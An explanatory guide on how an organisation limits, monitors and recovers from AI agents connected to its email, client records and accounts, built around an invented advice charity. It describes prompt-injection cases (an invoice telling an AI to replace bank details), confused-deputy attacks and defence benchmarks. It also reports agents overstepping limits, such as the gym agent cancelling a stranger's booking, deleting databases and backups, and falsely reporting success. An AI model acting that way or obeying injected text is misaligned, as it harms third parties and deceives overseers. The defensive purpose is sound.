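# Permissions, monitoring, escalation and recovery for AI connected to an organisation's data and finance systems

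## What changes when an AI system is connected to an organisation's accounts?

An AI agent is an AI system that can take actions through software tools, such as sending a message or changing a record, as well as produce text. Companies, public bodies and charities now connect agents to their email, client records and accounting software so that the agents can do office tasks from start to finish. Here, "accounts" means both staff logins and financial records.

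The methods for controlling an agent come largely from older fields. Computer security provides ways to limit and record what a program does, and accounting provides segregation of duties, the rule that no one person or program may request, approve and carry out the same transaction. An agent is a new kind of thing to control because it chooses its own steps, and it may choose different ones tomorrow for the same request. A payroll program, by contrast, follows the same steps every month, and an auditor can read them in advance.

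### From answering to acting

A chatbot's mistakes stay on the screen until a person acts on them. If it drafts a letter with the wrong appointment date, the caseworker can correct the date before posting it. An agent with access to the mailbox can send the letter itself, before the caseworker has checked it.

*Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), a post by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes the change as a loop in which the agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts, and repeats until it finishes or needs a person's input. The post's example is a request to submit receipts from a business trip. The agent transcribes each photo, extracts the amount and vendor, assigns a category and files the claim. Then the expenses system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap. The agent has no record of the cap, so it asks permission to fetch the expenses policy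 from the company's shared drive. Unscripted steps like this make an agent useful, but they also mean that nobody can list beforehand every system a task will touch.

Anthropic divides an agent into four parts: the model, the harness (the instructions and guardrails under which the model runs), the tools, and the environment (the files and systems the agent can reach). A well-trained model can still do harm through a poorly designed harness or an overly permissive tool. This is mostly good news for an organisation that buys its agent, because although it has no say in how the developer trained the model, it chooses the tools and the data, and usually some of the rules.

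The risk also depends on how long the agent runs alone. In ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI*, Zack Korman, who heads the AI security firm Embroidery, says the risk is greater when a user starts a long, difficult task and then walks away. He thinks an agent is unlikely to be doing serious harm in the background during a back-and-forth chat.

### An example charity

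The example here is an invented charity that gives advice to the public, with round numbers for easy arithmetic. It has 15 staff, an annual income of £900,000, one shared enquiries mailbox, 4,000 client records, a donor database, an accounting package and one bank account.

The organisation's agent takes 400 actions a day, where an action is one call to one system, such as opening an email, looking up a record or saving a draft. A person must approve 40 of these actions before they happen, and the other 360 go ahead without prior review.

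### One request, from the model to the record

A client emails to say that she has moved. A caseworker asks the agent to update her record and write back to confirm.

The model receives the email and the caseworker's instruction, and produces a request to replace the old address on the record with the new one. This request is only text, so the record has not changed yet. The charity can influence what the model requests through written instructions, for example that the agent may change only the fields a caseworker names. Instructions and training make the model more likely to act as intended, but do not guarantee it. An approval gate is a firmer control, in which the software around the model holds an action until a named person allows it. Anthropic describes three settings for each action in its own products: always allow, ask for approval, or block.

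A connector is the software link through which an agent reaches another system, here the client database. It offers a fixed list of operations. If the list includes "update address" but not "delete record", the database will never receive a deletion request through the connector, even if the model produces one. The connector is also a good place to count and cap calls.

The connector gains access to a system by presenting a token, a digital key that works for whoever holds it. Each token has a scope, the set of operations it permits, such as reading mail but not sending it. The charity can narrow the scope and make the token expire soon. It can also issue the agent its own token instead of lending it a caseworker's. The agent's actions then appear under the agent's name, and staff can cancel its access without locking out a colleague.

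The target system, here the client database, comes last. It checks the token, applies any rules it has, and changes the address. Those rules apply to every caller, including a thief who uses a stolen token without going through the agent. The database can also keep the old address, which makes the change easy to reverse.

The confirmation email then follows the same route, but with a different connector, token and target system. Staff can restore an address in a minute, but if the agent emails the client's details to the wrong person, nobody can take them back.

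### Four controls, each behind the last

Permissions determine what the agent can do. They should follow the principle of least privilege, which means a person or program gets only the access its task needs, for only as long as it needs it. Permissions can't prevent a wrong action that falls within them. For example, an agent allowed to update addresses can still confuse two people called Mrs Khan and change the wrong one's address.

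Monitoring relies on an audit log, which records who or what took each action, when, and on whose authority. The agent cannot alter this log, and its own account of its work is no substitute for it. Paul Cragg, chief technology officer at the security company NormCyber, told ITPro that an agent sometimes deletes data or bypasses a control and then reports that the task went fine.

Logs and alerts help only if someone acts on them, and an alert that arrives at six on a Friday evening may go unanswered. The charity therefore also needs an escalation path, the agreed order in which people are alerted, with what each may decide and how soon they must answer. Even then, people take time to respond, and the agent may keep acting until someone halts it. At 400 actions in an eight-hour day, the charity's agent takes 50 an hour. If a fault begins at ten in the morning and someone halts the agent at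 three, staff have 250 actions to check, assuming that the agent kept to its usual pace.

Recovery deals with what happened in those five hours. Staff can restore data to a recovery point, the latest moment to which a backup allows them to return. If they cannot reverse an action, they can take a compensating action to offset it, such as sending a correction after a wrong email. Neither method can undo some harms, most plainly the disclosure of a client's circumstances. The less the charity could repair afterwards, the less it should permit the AI system to do. A useful measure for setting those permissions is exposure, the most that can be lost or disclosed before someone notices and stops it.

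This arrangement works only if one control can fail without disabling the others. If an agent can edit the log, the mistake that monitoring is meant to catch can also damage the record of it. Backups are similarly vulnerable if the agent can reach them. When an agent at the software company PocketOS deleted the live database, the backups were deleted too, according to IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?*.

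### Three causes of unexpected behaviour

Suppose the charity's log shows that the agent changed the bank details on a supplier's record at 14:02. Three quite different sequences of events could have produced that entry.

The agent may have erred or overreached. For example, when asked to tidy up duplicate suppliers, it might have merged two firms with similar names. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), which houses the country's cyber security centre, cited press reports of a real case of overreach at an Australian gym. An AI assistant booked classes further ahead than the gym allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not approved the removal, and the agent could not reverse it. According to a commentary in SC Media, the user had asked to move up the list, and the agent moved him from fourth to third by cancelling the place of the person ahead of him. The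 booking system did not check whether whoever sent a request had the right to cancel other members' places. No attacker was involved. On the commentary's reading, the gym had a rule that its software did not enforce.

Alternatively, something the agent read may have misled it. For example, an invoice could have contained an instruction for any AI system to replace the bank details on file, which the agent followed. This is prompt injection, in which someone places text in material the agent reads, such as an email, and the agent treats it as an instruction. Anthropic gives the example of a message in an inbox that tells the agent to forward the last ten emails to an outsider, who has no access to the mailbox except through the agent. Security specialists call such an agent a confused deputy, a trusted program with wide access that is led to use it for someone who lacks that access.

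Someone may instead have stolen the agent's access. Perhaps a former volunteer's laptop still held a copy of the agent's token, and whoever found the laptop used the token from another city. In that case the model played no part, so better instructions or training would not have prevented the misuse. The log still names the agent because the accounting package identifies it only by the token.

The response depends on what happened. After an overreach, the charity narrows the agent's scope or adds a rule in the target system. After an injection, it reviews what outside material the agent reads and which tools the agent can use while reading it. After a theft, it cancels the token at once. If a manager mistakes a theft for an error and only rewrites the agent's instructions, the thief will still have access.

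Official bodies have begun to make a similar distinction. In October 2026, three US agencies published ten voluntary practices for incidents with rogue agents (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*). According to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, the agencies reserve the term "control incident" for significant actions that breach an agent's limits without direction from an operator or an adversary. They wrote mainly for those who train and test highly capable agents, so a charity can use the distinction but should not expect the document to suit its own operations.

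### How often it happens

Nobody has a reliable rate for how often AI systems harm organisations without an outside attacker. Halamish and Tokarev (2026) give the most detailed count in *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, a study by the data security company Cyera. They gathered 7,246 public reports from September 2023 to May 2026, sorted them with an AI model and reviewed the results by hand. They kept 344 cases relevant to businesses and found direct harm to an organisation, with no outside attacker, in 188 of them.

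That figure should be treated with caution. Cyera, which sells protection against the problem it is counting, published *The Helpful Agent Problem Part III* (2026) in a series that promotes the launch of its product Agent Guardian. The study's three incident categories total 218, which matches neither 188 nor 344. Some entries are stalled robotaxis. Others rest on one user's complaint, such as a report that an agent asked to close a single cryptocurrency position moved nearly the whole balance of one wallet into another. The largest group of damage cases, 65 deletions, comes overwhelmingly from agents that write software, which is very different from an advice charity's work.

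The count may also be far too low. Halamish and Tokarev believe they see only a fraction of cases, since an organisation that leaks a password and quietly fixes the problem has no reason to announce it. They found 27 cases from January to November 2025 and a sharp rise from December, which they link to the spread of coding agents. Nobody can tell whether individual agents became more dangerous without knowing how many were in use in each period. The study is decent evidence that agents cause this kind of damage in many forms without an attacker's involvement, but it can't show how likely a charity is to be affected.

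IT Brew cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 65% of enterprises reported at least one harmful incident with an AI agent, but that figure does not measure the risk of a single action. In its *Incident Report* of August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs. The test conditions were deliberately permissive, and the institute cannot yet say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

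Part of the trouble is that people disagree about what counts as an incident. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), a digest of submissions to the US standards agency NIST, records that Anthropic and Microsoft both think existing incident definitions fit poorly when an authorised agent causes harm. Those definitions suit break-ins, so they are a poor fit for the gym's agent, which did not break in.

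The example charity's error rate therefore has to be an assumption. Suppose its agent takes one wrong action a week, and that action always needs approval. Over a five-day week the agent takes 2,000 actions and staff see 200 requests for approval, so one request in 200 is wrong. This assumption is generous to the charity in one respect, because a person sees every wrong action before it takes effect. If the wrong action were instead among the 360 a day that don't need approval, nobody would see it until someone read the log.

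### The six agencies' guidance

The main official document on the subject is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. Six cyber security agencies wrote it: the directorate's cyber security centre, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and National Security Agency, and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The New Zealand edition, from NCSC-NZ, is dated 1 May 2026. The agencies sort the risks into five categories and illustrate each with a scenario.

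| Category | What can go wrong | The agencies' scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | The agent has more access than its task needs, or someone steals its keys | An attacker takes over a minor tool that a procurement agent uses, then alters contracts and approves payments with the agent's access |
| Design and configuration | The system checks permissions only at start-up, or has weak barriers between its parts | An attacker compromises a scheduling add-on in a customer support system and reaches billing and refunds |
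| Behaviour | The agent takes a harmful shortcut, misreads a request, deceives, or follows a manipulator | An insider asks an agent to install security patches and "clean up" the firewall logs, and it deletes them |
| Structural | A fault spreads through linked agents and tools | Agents hand unclear tasks back and forth until the system strains, and later agents treat invented results as true |
| Accountability | Nobody can trace what caused an action | Several agents process a payment or record between them, an error appears, and scattered logs hide its source |

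The categories describe weaknesses, so they don't match the three causes one to one. Token theft falls under privilege, while prompt injection appears under behaviour and again wherever outside data enters the system. The gym case belongs under behaviour, where the Australian Signals Directorate placed it. The procurement scenario is the most relevant to anyone with an accounting package. Its agent both deals with vendors and handles approvals, which already breaks segregation of duties. The log looks legitimate because every fraudulent action is recorded under a trusted name.

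The agencies advise organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks", and to consider whether a simpler solution would do the job. They also say that, until standards and testing mature, organisations should assume that an agent may behave unexpectedly and should put containment and reversibility ahead of efficiency. The UK centre said in its own summary, quoted by DIGIT, that an agent whose actions an organisation cannot understand, monitor or contain "is not ready for deployment". Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the centre added interim advice in August on isolation, human oversight and tight access, pending formal guidance. The accountants' body ICAEW notes that the August advice is meant for small organisations as well as large ones.

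The joint guidance is expert judgement, with illustrative scenarios and no measurements of how much any control reduces harm. It is written for governments, operators of critical infrastructure and industry, who have security staff to carry out its long lists of recommendations. Taken strictly, it would also rule out much of what the example charity wants. People write to an advice charity about debts, illness and family trouble, so neither the 4,000 client records nor the enquiries mailbox is "non-sensitive". Yet the same agencies recommend human approval for high-impact actions, which makes sense only if some agents are given work that could lead to such actions.

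The example charity goes beyond the strict advice by connecting its agent to client records at all, and its trustees should make that decision knowingly. Because they have to assume the agent may behave unexpectedly, they can ask before switching on each connector whether staff could put right, by the next day, the worst thing it allows the agent to do. Staff could correct a changed address and could perhaps recover a payment that has left the bank, but they could not undo the sending of an email containing a client's history.

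## How are an AI system's permissions defined and limited?

A permission is a rule that software uses to allow or refuse a request, regardless of the reason for it. To set an agent's permissions, an organisation takes six steps: it lists the agent's tasks, lists the data and operations each task needs, gives the agent its own identity, issues it a token with limited access that expires, has its systems check every call as it arrives, and later reviews or cancels the access. Security staff have long done the same for people and ordinary programs, but an agent's steps aren't scripted, so it is harder to list all the data and operations it will need.

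### From a list of tasks to an expiring token

For example, at the start of each month, the charity's fundraiser asks the agent to prepare a thank-you letter to everyone who gave in the previous month. The charity should write the task down in about that much detail, because a vaguer description such as "help with fundraising" would justify access to almost anything in the donor database.

For this task the agent needs donors' names and postal addresses, the amounts and dates of one month's gifts, and permission to save drafts in one folder. It does not need bank details, notes of past conversations, or permission to change or delete records. The Australian Signals Directorate gives two examples of access that is too broad: a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings instead of only the requesting user's, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. In both cases the operation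 is reasonable but the range of data is too wide, so each line of the list should name both the operation and the data it covers.

Next, the agent needs an identity, which means an account and keys that belong to it alone. The directorate recommends a register of approved agents. Systems should refuse any agent or key that is missing from the register, and staff should compare the register from time to time with the agents that are running. A one-page register would be enough for the charity. Help Net Security's *How to use NIST and ISO frameworks to govern AI agents* (2026) suggests recording who owns the agent, what it is for, which systems it can reach, and when it should be shut down.

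The charity then issues a token that lets the agent read last month's gifts and save drafts, and that expires after an hour. If the token leaks, whoever finds it has at most an hour to use it, compared with up to 8,760 hours for a token that lasts a year. Such leaks are an old problem. In *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US standards agency NIST, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo write that people often leave keys and tokens unprotected in configuration files and logs. Some services still offer only a plain key with no scope, so anyone who holds it can use everything the service provides. Newer protocols can tie a token to a second secret that the caller must prove it has, which makes a stolen copy much less useful.

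Each time the agent makes a call, the donor database should check whether the token is still valid, whether its scope includes this operation, and whether it covers this record. A check at login alone would miss later changes, such as the task being cancelled.

The last step is to review access. Help Net Security advises that temporary agents should expire automatically and that the access of long-lived ones should be justified regularly. It also recommends permissions that staff can revoke in real time, and considers quarterly reviews too slow. The charity can use both real-time revocation and quarterly reviews. Staff can cancel a misbehaving agent's access immediately, and a quarterly check of the register can find connectors that somebody switched on for a trial and forgot. The agent must not be able to widen its own access, which the Australian Signals Directorate says organisations should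 prohibit.

### A borrowed login or an account of its own

The quickest way to connect an agent is to give it a staff member's login. Fisher and Galluzzo say this has become common, and they object because nobody can then tell who did what.

| | The agent uses a staff member's login | The agent has its own account |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Everything that person can open, including systems the task never touches | What the organisation grants the agent, which may still be too much |
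| Traceability | The log gives the person's name for her own actions and for the agent's | The log gives the agent's name and, if the system records it, the name of whoever made the request |
| Revocation | Changing the password locks out the person as well | Staff can cancel the agent's access alone |

Suppose the fundraiser has a login to the accounting package because she covers for the finance officer in August. If she uses the same password everywhere and lends it to the agent, the agent can get into the accounts even though its job only needs names and addresses. If a donor later complains that somebody changed his record, the log can't show whether she or the agent did it. And a colleague who is worried about the agent can't stop it without locking the fundraiser out too, and so has good reason to hesitate.

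Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, told a conference in October that he "would not want to give an agent my privileges or roles", according to MeriTalk's *Agencies Urge AI Agent Access Limits, Weigh Human Oversight*. An agent that runs on someone's laptop under that person's user account raises the same concern, because it can impersonate the user and open whatever the user can open. NIST suggests running such an agent inside a sandbox, a sealed-off area of the computer that limits what the agent can access.

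Even with its own account, the charity's agent could give people access they shouldn't have. It serves 15 people, and its account has to cover whatever any of them may properly ask for, so it may have more access than most of them do. A volunteer who isn't allowed to see donor records could ask the agent to look one up. Delegation prevents this by using a token that identifies both the agent and the person it is working for, and the system allows only what both are permitted to do. The volunteer's lookup then fails because only the agent is permitted to read donor records.

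### NIST's unfinished work on agent identity

NIST's cybersecurity centre began its project on agent identity in February 2026 with a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), which proposed applying existing identity standards to agents. NIST asked for comments by 2 April on what new problems agents bring compared with other software, and which controls could prevent or limit prompt injection. It received more than 600 responses, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*.

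On 27 October, Booth and colleagues from NIST and the research organisation MITRE published ten design principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). According to Biometric Update's summary, every agent should have an identity distinct from the people it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. Systems should keep what an agent may do separate from what it decides to try, and should record its actions in a trail the agent cannot alter.

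NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet all ten. Its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still invites comments and lists a draft project description as a later step. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that a September 2026 executive order requires federal agencies to use for AI.) The final output will be a practice guide with example systems built from commercial products.

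A charity buying an agent now has no finished NIST guide to hold its supplier to, but it can refer to older standards that NIST considers a sound starting point. The main one is OAuth 2.0, the protocol behind the screen where users approve an app's access to their account. The charity can ask the supplier whether the agent gets its own account, how long its tokens last, and whether staff can cancel them without affecting anyone else's login.

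### A ladder of access and a score for each action

The operations a connector offers fall roughly into six levels, which give the agent increasing power: read, draft, change, send or execute, delete, and administer. Administering means changing permissions, including the agent's own.

The levels are only a rough guide to how dangerous an action is. For example, deleting a file that stays in a recycle bin for 30 days does less harm than emailing the wrong person. The Australian Signals Directorate therefore advises organisations to classify each action by its potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, but it doesn't provide a scale for doing so.

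The charity could score each action from 1 to 3 on impact, likelihood and reversibility, then multiply the three scores. For impact, 1 is a nuisance, 2 is harm to one person or the loss of a day's work, and 3 is harm to many people or to the whole charity. Likelihood runs from 1 for rare to 3 for frequent. For reversibility, 1 means staff can undo the action in minutes, 2 means they can undo it with some effort, and 3 means they can't undo it. The agent can take actions that score up to 4 without approval, needs a person's approval for those that score from 6 to 12, and never gets permission for anything higher.

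| Level | Example at the charity | Impact × likelihood × reversibility | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Look up last month's gifts | 1 × 2 × 1 = 2 | Allow |
| Draft | Save a thank-you letter for the fundraiser to check | 1 × 2 × 1 = 2 | Allow |
| Change | Correct a donor's postcode, with the old one kept | 2 × 2 × 1 = 4 | Allow |
| Send or execute | Email the letter to the donor | 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 | Ask a person |
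| Delete | Remove a record that looks like a duplicate | 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 | Ask a person |
| Administer | Create a login or widen the agent's own token | 3 × 1 × 3 = 9 | Withhold |

The last row deliberately departs from the scoring system. A score of 9 would normally require only approval, but the likelihood figure is little better than a guess, and if the true likelihood is three, the score is 27. The charity therefore needs a rule that denies the agent permission for any action that scores three for both impact and reversibility, whatever its likelihood.

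Permissions can also be more dangerous together than their separate scores suggest. Looking up gifts is harmless while the information stays inside the charity. But an agent that can read the whole donor file and send email can disclose that file, which would score three for both impact and reversibility. The charity should score the two permissions together before it grants the second.

A new agent can start at the lower levels. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends phased deployment, in which the organisation extends access as it learns how the agent behaves and withdraws it after failures. The charity might allow only reading and drafting for the first two months, then use the fundraiser's corrections to decide whether to let the agent change postcodes.

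### Why an instruction in a prompt is not a permission

The charity could also write "never delete a donor record" in the agent's instructions. That sentence would influence the model's next step, but so would the user's request and any emails and files the agent had opened. The model would usually comply. But the database never receives the instruction, so if the model produces a deletion request anyway and the token permits deletion, the database will delete the record.

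*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a study led from the University of California, Berkeley, tested how well text alone can defend an agent against malicious instructions. On ASB, a benchmark that plants such instructions in the results an agent's tools return, 70.3% of attacks succeeded without any defence. The study then tested three text-only defences. The first put markers around the user's request and told the agent to carry out nothing else, the second repeated the user's task after each tool result, and the third told the agent to disregard every command outside that task. None of them reduced the attacks effectively.

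These tests used GPT-4o, now an old model, and newer ones resist such attacks better. Instructions are still worth writing because they prevent many honest mistakes, but the charity should assume that an agent may one day do anything its token permits. Felipe Fernandez, chief technology officer at the security company Fortinet Federal, said at a conference covered by MeriTalk, "You can't expect the model to protect itself." He recommends placing controls outside the agent and the model. His industry sells such controls, but the ASB results also support his recommendation.

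A connector that leaves out the delete operation is a much stronger limit than a written instruction not to delete, but it controls only the calls that pass through it. An agent that can also use a web browser might reach the donor database through the ordinary login page. Fisher and Galluzzo warn that even an agent with strictly limited access may gain more by exploiting a vulnerability or finding a forgotten login. A rule set in the target system applies however the request arrives.

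### The gym booking case

An Australian gym case that came to light in Melbourne in August 2026 shows what happens when the target system has no such rule. The user was running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 through OpenClaw, separate software that can work with various models. He had already used it for email, his calendar and restaurant bookings, according to SigmaLive's *AI agent hacks gym to secure pilates class spot*.

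When a user asked about moving up a gym's waiting list, his AI agent replied that it had already cancelled another member's place. The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* reports that the agent did this unprompted, while testing what it could do.

The agent said that the booking system had "zero authorisations checks on cancelling other people's reservations". Authentication establishes who is calling, while authorisation decides whether that caller may take a particular action on a particular booking. A narrower token scope would not have helped much, because gym members need to cancel bookings and it is reasonable for their tokens to permit it. The system lacked a rule about whose booking could be cancelled by whom. That rule belongs in the booking system because it holds the list of who booked what.

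OECD's *Claude AI Agent Hacks Melbourne Gym Booking System, Cancels User's Reservation* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the organisation's incident monitor, describes the agent as exploiting a security flaw. That is fair, although by the agent's own account it only had to send a cancellation, which the system accepted. The evidence is thin because the story rests on the user's account and his agent's messages. Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* reports that neither Anthropic nor the developer of the booking software had replied to requests for comment.

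Someone with technical skill could presumably have found the same gap by hand, but most members would never have looked. The agent found it while doing a chore. In their October practices, the three US agencies advise organisations to build controls "with the expectation that SI agents will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities", as quoted in The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*.

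The charity can't inspect the code of its donor database, but it can run a simple test before connecting the agent. A staff member logs in with a volunteer's level of access and tries to open or change something that belongs to another team. If the database allows this, the agent will be able to do it too, and the charity should ask the supplier for a fix before connecting the agent.

### How the procurement agent becomes a confused deputy

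In the six agencies' procurement scenario, an attacker takes over a minor tool and uses the agent's access to approve payments. The scenario contains three faults, and each needs a different repair. First, to avoid friction, the organisation gave the agent broad access to its finance systems, email and contracts. Second, it evaluated those permissions only once, when the agent went live. Third, other agents came to rely on the agent's output.

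The attacker had no access to the finance system, but he could get requests to a procurement agent that did, which made the agent a confused deputy. The finance system checked only that the agent was allowed to approve payments. With delegation, it would also have checked on whose behalf the agent was acting, and would have rejected a request that began with a minor tool that had no right to approve anything.

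However, a delegation check can allow a change that the user never requested. Suppose the charity's finance officer asks the agent to enter a batch of invoices, and one contains a hidden instruction to change a supplier's details. The check passes because the agent is working for the finance officer, who is allowed to change supplier details. Only a permission limited to entering invoices would stop the change. According to Biometric Update, NIST's position is that stopping a confused deputy takes a combination of controls, including delegation, least privilege and access decisions that follow fixed rules.

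The second fault is the stale permission. The agent kept using the organisation's first-day decision after the tools around it had changed. The agent in the agencies' customer support scenario has a similar weakness, because it relies on stored "allow" decisions when it should check again for each request. If the charity's agent looked up a volunteer's rights on Monday and stored the answer, and her placement ended on Friday, she could go on requesting donor records through the agent until somebody restarted it. With 400 actions a day, the charity can easily run a fresh check on each.

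The third is trust between agents. If one agent fully trusts another, whoever compromises the trusted agent can influence the one that relies on it. This could affect even a small charity, because its accounting package may come with its own assistant. Suppose the charity's agent writes "supplier verified" on a record, and the accounting assistant takes that as proof. An error or injection in the charity's agent would then get past the accounting assistant without any person having verified the supplier. The assistant should instead look for an entry that only the finance officer can make.

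When one agent hands work to another, it should pass on no more authority than it has. An agent that may only read a record, for example, shouldn't be able to pass on a right to change it. NIST points to Transaction Tokens, a specification still in development that is meant to carry the original authorisation along a chain of people and agents and narrow it at each step. The Australian Signals Directorate suggests giving agents separate roles, such as "Reader" and "Actuator". The agent that opens outside material would then be unable to act on what it finds there.

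### Policies that software enforces

A permission that fits one task exactly would stop most of these attacks, but nobody at the charity has time to write new rules for every request. Shi and colleagues designed Progent to automate this work. It sits between the agent and its tools and checks each call against a policy, which is a list of rules. Each rule names a tool and the inputs allowed with it. For example, a rule might let the agent send Slack messages only to Alice. Progent blocks any call that matches no rule.

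In the researchers' main example, a user asks the agent to carry out the tasks in an email titled "TODOs for the week". A language model reads the request and writes the first policy, which allows the agent only to search for that email. The email asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's Slack account, so the model proposes a wider policy that lets the agent read messages and post to Slack. When the agent learns the user's Slack name, the model narrows the Slack rule to that recipient. One of the recent messages contains an injected instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. No rule allows the agent to send email, so Progent blocks the attempt and the agent finishes the summary.

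An injection might fool the model that writes the policies, so Progent passes every proposed change to a solver, a program that works out by logic what a set of rules permits. If the new policy would allow no calls that the current one forbids, Progent applies it automatically. A change that would allow a new call needs approval, either from a person or from a setting the user chose in advance, so a fooled model can't grant more access by itself.

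The researchers tested the design on ASB and on AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, Slack, travel and office tasks in which attackers hide instructions in the material the agent reads.

| Benchmark and agent model | Attacks that succeeded with no defence | Attacks that succeeded with Progent |
|---|---|---|
| ASB, GPT-4o | 70.3% | 3.9% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| AgentDojo, Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.8% | 0.5% |
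| AgentDojo, Meta-SecAlign-70B | 4.8% | 0.3% |

Shi and colleagues obtained these figures with a setting that approved every request for more access, to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the first policy and each expansion of it, attack success on AgentDojo fell to zero. Progent also helped some models more than others, cutting attack success by 38.9 percentage points for GPT-4o but only 6.3 for Claude Sonnet 4, which already resisted most of the attacks. Most of the failures on ASB involved attack tools with names and descriptions very close to those of genuine tools. The researchers doubt a person could tell them apart without knowing which to trust.

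Progent checks an agent's calls to tools, so it can't stop an attack that only corrupts what the agent writes, such as a false figure in a summary. It also doesn't work for agents that work by clicking on a screen. The benchmarks measure attacks by outsiders, but the gym case had no outside attacker. Progent would have prevented that cancellation only if a rule had limited the agent to its user's own bookings.

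*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) also objects that people make mistakes when they write policies by hand, and that hostile text in a tool's results may lead the update mechanism to loosen the limits. The solver addresses the second problem only if whoever approves the expansions rejects the bad ones.

Other systems set the limits differently. CaMeL works out the permitted steps from the user's request before untrusted material can affect them, and FIDES labels data by how confidential and trustworthy it is, then tracks where it goes. According to Shi and colleagues, CaMeL requires changes to the agent's internal design and makes the agent less useful, while FIDES needs someone to label the data sources in advance. They say that Conseca and DRIFT, which are more similar to their own system, have a language model write the policies but do not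 verify those policies with fixed rules. Because Shi and colleagues built a rival system, a fair ranking would need an independent test.

### What narrow access costs in completed tasks

The usual objection to narrow access is that it makes an agent useless. This is partly right, because each limit might block a step that the task needs but nobody planned for.

In benchmark tests, Shi and colleagues found that when no attack was under way, agents with Progent completed about as many tasks as agents without it, or marginally fewer, depending on the model. During attacks, the agents with Progent completed more of their users' tasks.

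The design of the limits matters more than their strictness. The researchers also tested a cruder defence that picks the tools for a task at the start and removes the rest. It can't distinguish a message to Alice from a message to a stranger, so it either blocks the tool and prevents the task from being completed, or allows the tool and the attack with it. This defence prevented more tasks from being completed than Progent did, and stopped fewer attacks. A fixed Progent policy also did worse on both measures than one that could change during the task.

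Someone has to approve wider access during a task, though this may not take much time. On AgentDojo, only 6% of policy updates were requests for more access. If the charity's agent handled 50 tasks a day with four updates each, 12 of its 200 daily updates would need approval at that rate. Real office work could easily produce more, because staff requests often have less clear goals than benchmark tasks. If there are too many requests, people start clicking "allow" without reading, a habit that NIST calls consent fatigue.

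For a charity of 15 people, setting up the permissions is probably the larger burden. Someone has to write the task list, create the accounts and keep the register, and some of the charity's software may offer only full access or none. In that case, the charity can export the few columns the agent needs to a separate file and connect the agent to that file.

The objection is strongest for open-ended work. Tight limits don't hinder the agent in writing thank-you letters, because the fundraiser knows beforehand what the letters require. If she asks why donations fell in the spring, neither she nor the agent knows in advance which records will matter. She could let the agent read five years of gift records for a day, with donors' names removed and no permission to send or change anything.

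## What should it be allowed to do with email and client records?

An agent with full access to a mailbox reads text from strangers, can search years of private correspondence, and can write to anyone, a combination few other office systems allow. The example charity's enquiries mailbox is an especially hard case because it exists to receive email from people the charity has never met, many of whom describe a debt or an illness in their first message. Outsiders can't usually write in the client database, but an agent that handles both systems can carry text from the mailbox into its work on client records.

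### How an email becomes an instruction

Suppose a caseworker asks the agent to summarise the morning's enquiries. The agent's software combines the charity's standing instructions, the caseworker's request and the text of a dozen emails into one passage and gives it to the model. If one of the emails contains an instruction addressed to AI assistants, the model may follow it, because it cannot reliably distinguish instructions authorised by the charity from other text in the passage.

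The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, traces this weakness to what makes language models useful. They follow instructions written in ordinary language, whoever wrote them. Willison coined the term "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a web form and the website runs it. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by keeping commands and data apart. Nobody has found an equally dependable way to do this for language models, and Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) calls prompt injection "a fundamental, unsolved weakness in all LLMs" (large language models).

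People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, in which a user persuades a model to produce something its maker has forbidden. Willison thinks this confusion is harmful because it leads developers to dismiss injection as an embarrassment for the model's maker. If a stranger's email causes the charity's agent to disclose a client's debts, the client is harmed and the charity is responsible.

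The same model may also respond differently to the same text on different days, so a charity learns very little from sending its agent one hostile test email and seeing nothing happen.

### Three conditions for a leak

Willison argues that an attacker can steal data through an agent that has access to private data, exposure to untrusted text, and a way to communicate with the outside world, a combination he calls the "lethal trifecta". Email is the most obvious way to send data out, but a tool that loads an image from the web or shows the user a link to click can also pass information to whoever runs the website, because the web address can contain that information.

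Organisations tend to build this combination by accident, one connector at a time. Many connectors follow the Model Context Protocol, a standard that lets users mix tools from different suppliers. Willison gives the example of the official connector for GitHub, a site where programmers store code. This single tool met all three conditions because it could read public reports that anyone may file, open private code and publish changes. The charity could create the same combination with a mailbox connector, a client database connector and a web browser, even if each approval was sensible on its own.

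Meta turned Willison's argument into a design rule. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- it can process untrustworthy input;
- it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change something or communicate externally.

A session is a stretch of work during which the model keeps what it has read. If a task needs all three properties in one session, Meta wants human approval of the agent's actions or some other reliable check. Meta's third property is broader than Willison's because it includes any change to a system. An email with injected instructions that cause an agent to overwrite a client's record does harm even if no information leaves the charity.

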